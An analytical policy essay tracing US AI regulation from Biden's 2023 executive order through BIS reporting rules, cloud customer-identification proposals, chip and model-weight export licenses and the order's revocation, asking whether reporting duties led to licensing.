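The strongest opposition came from people who would not have had to report. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule as a misuse of emergency powers. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst there, called the administration's actions "a dangerous precedent". The group objected to presidents using the Defense Production Act outside emergencies, and did not predict licensing in its announcement. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favors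 light regulation, was more moderate. It agreed that the government would benefit from better data on the AI industry, but wanted the duty to depend on a model's performance instead of compute. It also thought open-source projects would struggle with questions about who owns and possesses a model's weights, since their contributors often work informally and in several countries.

Groups worried about catastrophic risks supported the rule and wanted it to require more. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* endorses it on behalf of a youth movement for safe AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit, warned that the gap between notice dates might tempt developers to start risky training runs just after filing a report. It proposed that a company that unexpectedly decides on a large training run should tell BIS promptly, for example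 within one business week.

MIRI also argued that the thresholds might have to come down. By its figures, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, and MIRI worried that a fixed threshold would catch too few dangerous models. Ng had worried that a fixed threshold would catch too many companies, and since both concerns could be valid, BIS had good arguments for either raising or lowering it.

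MIRI wrote that the reports might be crucial for "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development", and it wanted BIS to ask how each datacenter could be shut down and who could give the order. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) is milder. The group urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and added that only required safety measures or clearer liability could keep companies from putting society at risk. Both groups considered reporting insufficient, but neither proposed a license in its comments on the rule.

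The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, did bring up licensing. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to create a registry of large collections of AI chips. Sellers would first report where their chips were and who had bought them. Within a year they would have to check the locations by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. Later, servers with AI chips would run only authorized software. Chaudhry wrote that with such hardware in place, "future measures like licensing" could control what people do with the chips. A permission could expire, or the issuer could revoke it, if the user engaged in "unapproved or unreported activities".

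This is an unusually concrete account of how reporting could lead to licensing, and it came from a supporter of the rule. BIS would learn from the reports who has the chips and use the registry to check the reports, and the chips would not work without a license. But the comment is evidence only of what one advocacy group thought possible. Chaudhry mentioned licensing as a possibility but left it out of the five formal recommendations, and conceded that some of the hardware requirements might exceed BIS's authority under the order. The proposed rule contained no licensing or hardware requirements of this kind.

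Law firms also told their clients that the reports could lead to further controls. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) says the reports would give BIS insight into activity "that may warrant imposition of further AI licensing controls". The firm had just described BIS's existing export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so it most likely meant more export licenses, not the domestic licensing that critics predicted. Dorsey (2024) was more explicit, writing that the information could lead to further regulation of "cross-border AI-related activities". Lawyers who deal with BIS would naturally expect this, because BIS regularly issues export licenses and has no comparable system for deciding what Americans may do at home.

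Bullock made the best case that the rule would prepare the government for stricter regulation. Most of the more ambitious plans for regulating advanced AI would require the government to collect and understand safety information, and BIS would learn to do both by running the reporting system. Bullock welcomed this as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". The same reasoning supports the critics' fear that a register would make later control easier, and it is more convincing than the idea that officials needed a list of names. Experienced staff are hard to find, and a new licensing office would have needed them from the first day. But they would have been just as useful to an agency that only set testing standards or investigated accidents.

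### The inquiry into open-weight models

The proposed rule is limited evidence of what officials wanted, because section 705 would not have let BIS require licenses even if officials had wanted it to. The order's inquiry into open-weight models is better evidence. The order directed the secretary of commerce to report to the president on the benefits, risks and implications of models whose weights are widely available, and to include "policy and regulatory recommendations" (NTIA, 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the part of Commerce that advises the president on communications and information policy. Its task was to advise, so it could have recommended restrictions that only Congress could impose.

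There was a serious reason to consider restrictions on publishing model weights, since a developer cannot take weights back after posting them. A rule that required developers to get approval before publishing the weights of powerful models would have been preclearance, and it would have restricted the open-source developers whom many of the order's critics were defending.

NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received hundreds. In March, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil-society groups and academics wrote to Raimondo to defend openness in AI. Nonprofits that generally favor regulating technology companies were therefore pressing for openness, as were venture capitalists.

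NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on July 30, 2024, compares three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond to specific risks, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second and recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time".

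NTIA based its decision on marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology. An open-weight model adds almost no risk by explaining a step in growing a bacterium that any student can find in a textbook. It may add a lot if it guides a novice through steps that would otherwise take years of laboratory training and that closed models refuse to help with. NTIA found too little evidence about these risks to justify restrictions. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions of how models would perform.

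Officials were explicitly invited to propose restrictions on open-weight models, the most controversial kind of release, but they declined and put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. This counts against the idea that the administration was looking for any opportunity to require permission. The inquiry also made new controls less likely, a possibility critics seldom considered, because anyone who wanted the government to limit open-weight models in the second half of 2024 had to explain why its own experts disagreed.

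The recommendation applied only to "currently available systems", in the words of an NTIA (2024) fact sheet, which made it narrower than the headlines suggested. The agency deliberately kept the option of restricting certain future classes of weights if their risks sufficiently outweighed their benefits, and the monitoring was meant to supply the evidence for that judgment. A critic could fairly describe this as a plan to gather information first and decide about restrictions later.

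NTIA also did not speak for all of Commerce. It had no licenses to issue, whereas BIS had issued them for decades and in January 2025 would require export licenses for some unpublished weights. An official could also, without contradiction, defend open weights and want OpenAI or Google to get permission before training their largest closed models. The inquiry did not address whether such permission should be required.

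NTIA acknowledged that, with monitoring alone, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous capabilities. That would be too late for an open-weight model, since anyone could have copied the weights by then. People who favored review before release could use this as their best argument, and it would grow stronger as models became more capable. Quarterly reports would have helped only in part, by telling officials about training plans and test results that outsiders could not see. The reports could have warned the government of a dangerous release, but the proposed rule would not have given it the power to stop one.

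## The cloud customer-identification rule, 2021 to 2026

BIS's survey and its proposed quarterly reports dealt mainly with American developers. A foreign developer could still train a large model by renting American machines from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of Biden's order addressed this by directing the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report on their foreign customers. The cloud rule grew out of an earlier Trump order and, unlike the reporting requirements for developers, included a power to block customers' access.

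### Two presidents' orders

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on "infrastructure as a service", the industry's term for renting servers and storage to customers who run their own software on them. According to the order, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), foreign hackers rented American servers to steal data and attack infrastructure, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get a court order. The order, which does not mention artificial intelligence, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

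Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021, under Biden, it asked for preliminary comments and received 21. It had still not proposed a rule when Biden signed his own order two years later.

Biden's order added two requirements. Under section 4.2(c), a provider would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person used its machines to train a large AI model with abilities that could help in cyberattacks, and identify that customer. Section 4.2(d) covered foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent American servers and rent them out again. Providers would have to make sure that resellers checked their own customers' identities too. Resellers would also have to report large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce.

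Until Commerce set its own conditions, a foreign customer's training run counted for cloud companies' reports only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. American developers had to report a model that crossed the operations threshold, whatever the size of the cluster. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster slightly below the cluster threshold, an American developer would have had to report it, but a cloud company would not have had to report a foreign customer's run of the same size. The order gives no reason for the difference.

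The legal basis also differed. In a letter to Congress dated October 30, 2023, Biden based sections 4.2(c) and (d) on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump had also used in 2021. Both presidents relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. The act allows prohibitions as well as reporting duties, so the government had a power over foreign cloud customers that it lacked over American developers.

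### Who would have had to check whom

On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that combined both presidents' instructions. The rule would have applied to American cloud providers and their American resellers, but not to the providers' foreign subsidiaries.

Suppose a startup in Brazil wants to rent servers from an American provider. Its Brazilian founder owns 60 percent, and an investor in California owns the rest. The provider would collect the startup's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses. It would then verify the identity of the startup and of any foreign individual who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would therefore verify the founder's identity but not the investor's, because the investor counts as a "United States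 person".

The provider could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would need written procedures for customers it could not identify, stating when it would refuse or close an account. It would have to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Every year it would have to certify to Commerce that its procedures were up to date and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

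American customers would have had to give the same basic information, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. The provider would not have had to verify their identities unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold the service to a foreigner. Anyone located in the United States counted as a United States person, so a Chinese citizen working in California would not have been a foreign customer.

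Most of the accounts would have had nothing to do with AI. The definition of cloud services included free trials, proxy services (which relay a user's internet traffic), and networks that deliver web pages and video. For these customers, the rule was a measure against hacking, which was the purpose of Trump's order.

### What counted as reportable AI training

A provider would have had to report when it knew that a transaction with a foreign person could allow that person to train a covered model. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to look into the facts. "Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include adjusting an existing model.

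The definition of a covered model was also broad. The model had to meet the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it had to be able to help with some part of a cyberattack. The examples included finding software flaws, writing disinformation and tricking people into revealing passwords. Almost any good chatbot can write a deceptive email, so in practice coverage would have depended on the technical conditions.

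Commerce planned to set and update those conditions through interpretive rules, which an agency can normally issue without asking for public comment first. Officials could have lowered the compute threshold by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, which gives some support to the critics who expected reporting duties to expand. Even then, the provider's duty would have been to report. The proposal covered completed as well as planned transactions, so a report could arrive after the customer had started training, and the customer did not need an answer from Commerce.

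### The power to bar customers

The proposal went furthest in its "special measures", which came from Trump's order. These measures would let Commerce prohibit accounts or impose conditions on them. Commerce could act against customers in a country where a significant number of people were using or reselling American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or against a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

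Before doing either, Commerce would have to investigate, consult six other senior officials, including the secretaries of state and defense, and consider the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. Its decision would take effect 30 days after publication. Commerce could not act solely because someone had trained a large model.

The table applies the test for licensing to each part of the proposal.

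| Element | Who could say no? | Is it a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The cloud company, if it can't identify a foreign customer | No, because officials don't decide on individual accounts |
| Records and yearly certificates | Nobody | No |
| Reports of AI training | Nobody | No, it is a reporting duty |
| Checks by foreign resellers | The American provider, which must drop a reseller that doesn't comply | No, though a reseller can't do business without them |
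| Ban on a person or country | Commerce | No, it is a prohibition, and accounts are lawful until Commerce acts |
| Conditions on accounts | Commerce | Possibly, if a condition requires Commerce's approval |

The last row shows the closest the proposal came to licensing. Commerce might, for example, have required everyone in a certain country to get its consent before renting American servers. That would have been a license for foreign customers, covering a hospital's website as well as an AI lab's training run. An American developer training a model in the United States would not have needed one.

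Commerce also asked the public whether it should "receive and approve" every American cloud provider's identity-checking program. If providers had needed that approval to stay in business, it would have been close to a license. But Commerce only asked about approval. Its proposal let officials inspect a program and point out shortcomings, and let providers with strong security practices apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

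The penalties would have been much heavier than the $10,000 maximum fine for developers who withheld reports. Breaking the rule could have led to civil or criminal penalties under the emergency law, which allows fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations. But these penalties would not have given Commerce a say in whether the training went ahead.

### Reasons and objections

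Commerce argued for identity checks because a police legal demand to an American cloud company is of little use if the company doesn't know who its customer is, or if the customer bought through a foreign reseller that keeps no records. The two-year retention period was meant to give investigators time to find an attacker after an account had closed. Commerce also said that large-scale rented computing had "raised considerable concern" about who was behind certain AI training runs, since attackers might use the resulting models to automate their work.

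Many commenters in 2021 supported keeping better records. Others said that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, that compliance would be expensive, and that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. Commerce made some concessions. Trump's order had listed national identification numbers among the records to keep, but Commerce dropped them from its 2024 proposal as unduly burdensome.

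The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, shared the government's goal but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that several deficiencies would make the proposal ineffective. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but urged BIS not to monitor AI training until allies had agreed to adopt complementary rules. This was a good objection, because a developer who wants to avoid American reporting can rent servers in a country that doesn't require it, and the United States would then lose both the customer and the information.

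Two days after Trump signed the 2021 order, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability "to monitor and track users" of internet services. The 2024 proposal strengthened this privacy concern because providers would have collected information from Americans and because it covered proxy services, which some people use to stay anonymous. Commerce asked whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that turned out to be purely American, but did not propose requiring it.

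### What survived the revocation

Commerce appears never to have finished the rule, and without a final rule the proposal bound nobody. In early 2026, an index of Federal Register documents, frtracker.app's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), listed no final rule for the proposal. This is weak evidence because the index is run by a third party and its entry is incomplete.

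When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended its instructions on AI training reports and foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, a separate order Trump had issued in 2021. In his last weeks in office, Biden had treated that order as part of the continuing cyber emergency when he took further measures in *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Commerce could therefore still complete the identity-check rule under the 2021 order.

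The special measures, the strongest power in the proposal, also formally survived. But Trump's order forbids Commerce to impose them until 180 days after it issues a final rule on identity checks.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Another set of BIS rules, begun before both Biden's order and the 2024 proposal, did lead to licenses for remote computing. BIS says it restricted China's access to advanced chips on October 7, 2022, and tightened the controls on October 17, 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the 2023 rules required a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, so an exporter needed a license to ship these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS reaffirmed this requirement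 in May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The controls had a large gap because BIS had advised that providing computing power over a network is not an export. It gave that advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not get a license to buy 10,000 advanced chips could therefore rent the same chips in a Malaysian data center.

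Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap with legislation. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology much as it controls physical exports. The House passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026. The bill would extend export licensing to rented chips but would give BIS no role in approving what American developers train or release in the United States.

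In a January 2026 rule on chip exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to address remote users through its existing licenses. The rule required buyers to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. Applicants also had to list any remote users who were based, or had parent companies, in China, Russia or six other places. This brought back something like the customer checks of 2024, but officials now wanted the information to decide applications for a license that already existed.

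### The license of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended licensing to data centers. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the parties know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, are exempt.

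Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

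12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Biden's order had set its cluster threshold at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about 133 times the 750 in the 2026 rule. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The 2026 rule therefore covers customers far too small to have appeared in the 2024 training reports, and it applies to running models as well as training them.

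Chips split among several sites count together toward the threshold if the sites are networked to work as one. If a data center buys chips for European clients and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a license at that point. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

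The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. For companies headquartered in the United States, filing certain reports can take the place of these licenses.

All this is licensing, but it applies to exports. It binds chip exporters, the owners and operators of overseas data centers, and others who transfer the chips abroad, whatever their nationality. An American cloud company that runs a data center in Malaysia may need a license to serve a large Chinese customer. The customer doesn't apply for the license, but it loses the computing power if BIS refuses. An American developer can still train a model in Texas and release it without asking BIS. Even a company that serves Chinese customers from a Texas data center seems to fall outside the rule if it bought its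 chips in the United States, since it has exported nothing.

### Did the 2024 proposal lead to the 2026 license?

The 2024 proposal may have contributed to the later licensing rule. It treated foreigners' use of rented chips as a security problem in itself, when export law largely ignored it. It also called for cloud companies to identify their customers' ultimate owners, and data centers now have to do much the same to know whether they need a license. Officials who had spent years drafting customer checks may have found the later rule easier to imagine and write.

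The evidence that the new control grew out of chip export controls is much stronger. BIS announced a license requirement for chips going to Chinese companies anywhere in the world 13 days before Biden signed his order. If a company needs a license to buy a chip but can rent one freely, the government has an obvious reason to close the gap. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster likewise places it in a series of chip controls that had expanded, with interruptions, since October 2022.

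The rule also borrowed little from the customer-identification proposal. It relies on export regulations instead of the cyber emergency and uses a different threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release announcing the rule, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The release says the rule was needed to match restrictions on physical shipments and does not mention the proposal.

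The proposed rule was never finished, so it also produced no reports that could have supplied a list of companies to license. Even a finished version would have missed many of the relevant data centers. For example, a Malaysian company that owns its chips and rents them to a Chinese developer would not have had to report, because it is neither an American cloud provider nor a reseller of one.

Export policy would therefore very probably have produced the November 2026 license even without Biden's order or the 2024 proposal. The chip controls did follow the pattern of a slippery slope, expanding from shipments to China, to shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, to computers those companies only rent. But the controls began in 2022 as license requirements, so their growth is evidence that licensing can spread, and provides little evidence about whether reporting turns into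 licensing.

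## The export license on model weights and the revocation of the order, January to May 2025

Export controls also produced the only license that the Biden administration required for AI models themselves. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued an interim final rule, the kind that takes effect while an agency is still collecting comments. Under the rule, companies would need a license to send the unpublished weights of the largest models abroad. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order. Trump revoked the order on January 20, but the rule remained. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

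### What needed a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, covered chips as well as weights. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips from a list of countries that included China to the whole world. Most countries outside a group of close partners would get a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data centers that the bureau had vetted could receive more.

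The control on weights had no precedent, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). A company needed a license to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. It also needed one to transfer them between foreign countries or between recipients within a foreign country. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing data did not.

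BIS chose to control weights because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, but a thief can instantly send a copy anywhere. With the weights, the thief can also run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS called the risks from "even one case of diversion" extreme, so it planned to refuse most applications to send weights to companies based outside the partner countries.

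BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because it thought that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing. Companies already stored them around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones. Officials expected the next generation, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures.

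The 18 partners included Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in one of them or in the United States could receive weights without applying for a license, even at a site in a third country. The site could not be in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, and the storage facility had to meet security requirements.

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open-weight model is as capable. The table shows when the company would have had to apply for a license.

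| What the company does | License application? |
|---|---|
| Trains another model of the same size in Texas | No |
| Sells Americans access to the model | No |
| Sells a Brazilian business access over the internet | No, because the weights stay in the United States |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No, because the rule exempts published weights |
| Copies the weights to its own servers in Brazil | No, if the site meets the security requirements |
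| Gives the weights to a British company in London | No, on the same condition |
| Gives the weights to a Brazilian company | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| Gives the weights to a Chinese company | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |

### What the rule left free

Developers could train and release models in the United States without asking BIS. They could even publish a model's weights online, which would make them available worldwide, including in China, and is the hardest kind of release to reverse. A company that kept its weights private would have needed a license to send them to a firm in São Paulo.

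BIS defended this exemption mainly on economic and social grounds. Open weights help small research groups study AI safety, and small companies had used them to build some of the leading translation apps. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". It cited NTIA's July 2024 report, which advised against restricting open weights, and like NTIA it left open the possibility of restricting them later.

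The threshold for closed models could also have risen as open-weight models improved. If a developer had published a model as capable, on common benchmarks, as one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the rule would have stopped covering closed models trained with less than that, without any amendment. Andrew Ng's warning that more and more small companies would come under the rules had assumed a fixed threshold.

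The rule came closest to regulating domestic work in its provisions on foreign staff and cloud customers. BIS exempted regular permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, which kept the license requirement from disrupting laboratories with foreign researchers.

BIS also warned cloud companies about American subsidiaries of foreign firms. Such a customer could legally rent machines to train a model above the threshold, but the cloud company should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, one of them would need to apply for a license.

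The rule imposed more restrictions in other countries than in the United States. A French developer that trained a closed model on chips made with American technology would have needed the US government's permission to give the weights to a Brazilian client, while an American developer could release a similar model within the United States without permission.

BIS based the license rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licenses for exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. The act also lets BIS issue final rules without first publishing a proposal for comment. The milder rule on quarterly reports had gone through public comment and was still a draft in January 2025. The license therefore came into effect before the reports that were predicted to lead to it.

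### What BIS took from the order

Biden's order made the diffusion rule easier to write. In 2023 a reader of Zvi's blog had predicted that later lawmakers would reuse the order's ready-made concepts, such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds". BIS used both within fifteen months, quoting the order's definition of model weights and adopting the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It did not credit the order for the threshold, but its staff had just spent months drafting a reporting rule that used the same figure.

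The order also produced some of the evidence that BIS relied on. NTIA's report on open weights supported the rule's largest exemption. BIS cited another report produced under the order, the Department of Homeland Security's April 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, when it argued that advanced models were dangerous enough to control.

The companies' own reports had less visible influence on the rule. BIS did not mention its 2024 survey in the rule, although confidentiality law would have limited what it could reveal. The survey may have informed its judgment that developers keep their best closed weights to themselves, or its forecast of how fast computing clusters would grow. But BIS didn't need a register to run the scheme, because exporters had to work out whether the rule covered their models, or ask BIS, and then apply for a license.

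The rule came more from chip policy than from Biden's order. BIS described its new limits on large clusters as "a logical extension" of the chip controls it had imposed since October 2022. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, wrote that the rule concluded a four-year effort to limit China's access to advanced chips while keeping the American lead in AI. The chip controls gave BIS its legal power, its purpose and most of its process for reviewing applications. Without Biden's order, BIS would probably still have restricted chips worldwide. It might also have restricted weights, but perhaps with a different threshold or fewer exemptions.

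The rule was unpopular with the industry before BIS published it. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) reported that a draft dated December 10 leaked in early January, and described the draft as aimed squarely at the most advanced models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that many technology companies and their allies warned the rule would disrupt and harm American business.

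These were objections to the export license itself, and it is unclear whether any of the order's critics cited the rule as proof of their prediction. They could reasonably have done so, because in January 2024 BIS was asking companies about their largest models, and within a year it was restricting the export of those models' weights, using the same threshold. This supports the fear that a compute threshold, once official, will be reused in stricter rules, but it doesn't confirm the prediction that American developers would need licenses, because BIS didn't require one for domestic training or release.

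### The rescission of the license

The Trump administration said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The announcement contained no objection to export licenses in general, and on the same day BIS issued new guidance to keep American chips from Chinese AI developers.

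Because of Kessler's instruction, no company ever faced enforcement of the license on model weights. But the rescission was formally less complete than the announcement suggested. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explained that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission and had yet to publish an official notice or a replacement. The Federal Register's entry for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to a planned regulation whose title begins with "Rescinding". However, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) pointed out that the government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 listed only a plan for BIS to rescind "portions" of the rule.

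BIS sent a replacement for Biden's framework to White House reviewers on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. The draft would have barred exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world without American approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). On March 5, Commerce had called Biden's framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. An unnamed official said the new rule "was always a draft and remains a draft", according to the Reuters article *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

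After the replacement was withdrawn, the license requirement for exporting model weights apparently remained in the regulations in March 2026 but was not enforced. The two administrations disagreed more about the terms of export licensing than about whether to use it.

### The revocation of Biden's order

Trump had campaigned on repealing the 2023 order. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party also promised to repeal it, saying that it hindered AI innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The party instead supported AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing, and its platform did not mention licensing.

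On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. The legal database CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* places the AI order at section 2(ggg), which makes it the fifty-ninth item on the list. Executive Order 14148 contains no separate reason for revoking it.

Trump explained the new policy three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and credited free markets with America's lead in AI. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order also required officials to write an AI action plan and review policies that stemmed from Biden's order. They were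 to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new policy.

By December, Trump was describing the repeal in stronger terms. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from that month, calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". It also says Trump revoked that policy under Executive Order 14179, although the order of January 20 had already revoked it.

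The revocation did not affect every measure in the same way, because some of them rested on other laws or orders.

| Measure | Source of authority | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to make AI developers report | Biden's order, citing the Defense Production Act | Ended at once |
| Interim compute thresholds | Biden's order | Ended at once |
| Instructions on foreign customers' AI training and on resellers | Biden's order, citing emergency powers | Ended at once |
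| Draft rule on quarterly reports | Defense Production Act, at the order's direction | Never took effect |
| Power to survey industries | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Survived, subject to renewal by Congress |
| Plan for identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's own order of 2021 | Survived, without a final rule |
| License to export model weights | Export Control Reform Act | Survived until BIS dropped enforcement in May |

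The last row shows that the license requirement remained in place for 113 days after Trump ended the government's instruction to collect reports. This is further evidence that the license did not depend on the reporting duty.

BIS never issued a final version of its draft rule on quarterly reports (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), and it is uncertain whether it formally withdrew the draft. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as unfinished, but that entry relies on a copy from November 2024. An automated tracker still listed the draft as a proposed rule in early 2026, though trackers can miss a withdrawal.

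The answer would matter little in practice, because BIS had written the draft to carry out an order that Trump had revoked. But as long as section 705 is in force, BIS can survey AI companies again, as it did in January 2024, without a new law.

### A prediction cut short

Biden's order lasted 448 days, which is too short a time to test a prediction about where regulation would eventually lead. Suppose the critics were right, and the reporting duty had a 50 percent chance of leading to licensing within ten years. If that chance was spread evenly over time, the probability of seeing a license within the order's lifetime was only

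1 − 0.5^(448 ÷ 3,652) ≈ 8 percent

An observer might at first have given equal odds to the critics' theory and to its opposite, that reports never lead to licensing. After 448 days without a license, that observer should still have given the critics' theory a probability of about 48 percent. Even that small drop may be too large, because officials need time to build up staff and routines, so a step toward licensing was probably less likely in the first year than in the fifth.

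The critics may also have helped to end the order. Their complaint that it threatened innovation reappeared in the Republican platform, and Marc Andreessen later said that his meetings with Biden's officials had helped persuade him to support Trump. If fear of licensing contributed to the repeal, the critics' warning may have helped prevent the licensing they predicted. In that case, the repeal wouldn't show that their prediction was wrong.

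It is hard to say how much the warnings mattered. Trump revoked many of Biden's orders on the same day, including ones unrelated to AI, and might have revoked this one even if nobody had mentioned licensing. But Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed on January 14, 2025, stayed in force until July 23, according to CounselStack. This suggests that Trump objected to the 2023 order in particular, though the newer one may have come too late for the list. Neither the platform nor Trump's January orders gave licensing as a reason for repeal. Opposition to burdensome reports, or to the order's language on discrimination, would have been enough reason to repeal it.

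Critics can't count licensing as proof of their prediction and also count its absence as a success because they stopped it. Officials' actions before the order was revoked are better evidence. BIS kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations in its draft reporting rule, and the license it later imposed on AI models applied only to exports. These choices count modestly against the prediction, whatever the reasons for the revocation.

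The repeal is stronger evidence against the idea that regulation only ever tightens. Trump ended the reporting duty with one line in a long list, and Kessler stopped the export license with an instruction to his staff. Both measures were easy to undo because they depended on executive branch decisions. A reporting duty set by statute is harder to remove, which leaves more time in which it could lead to licensing.

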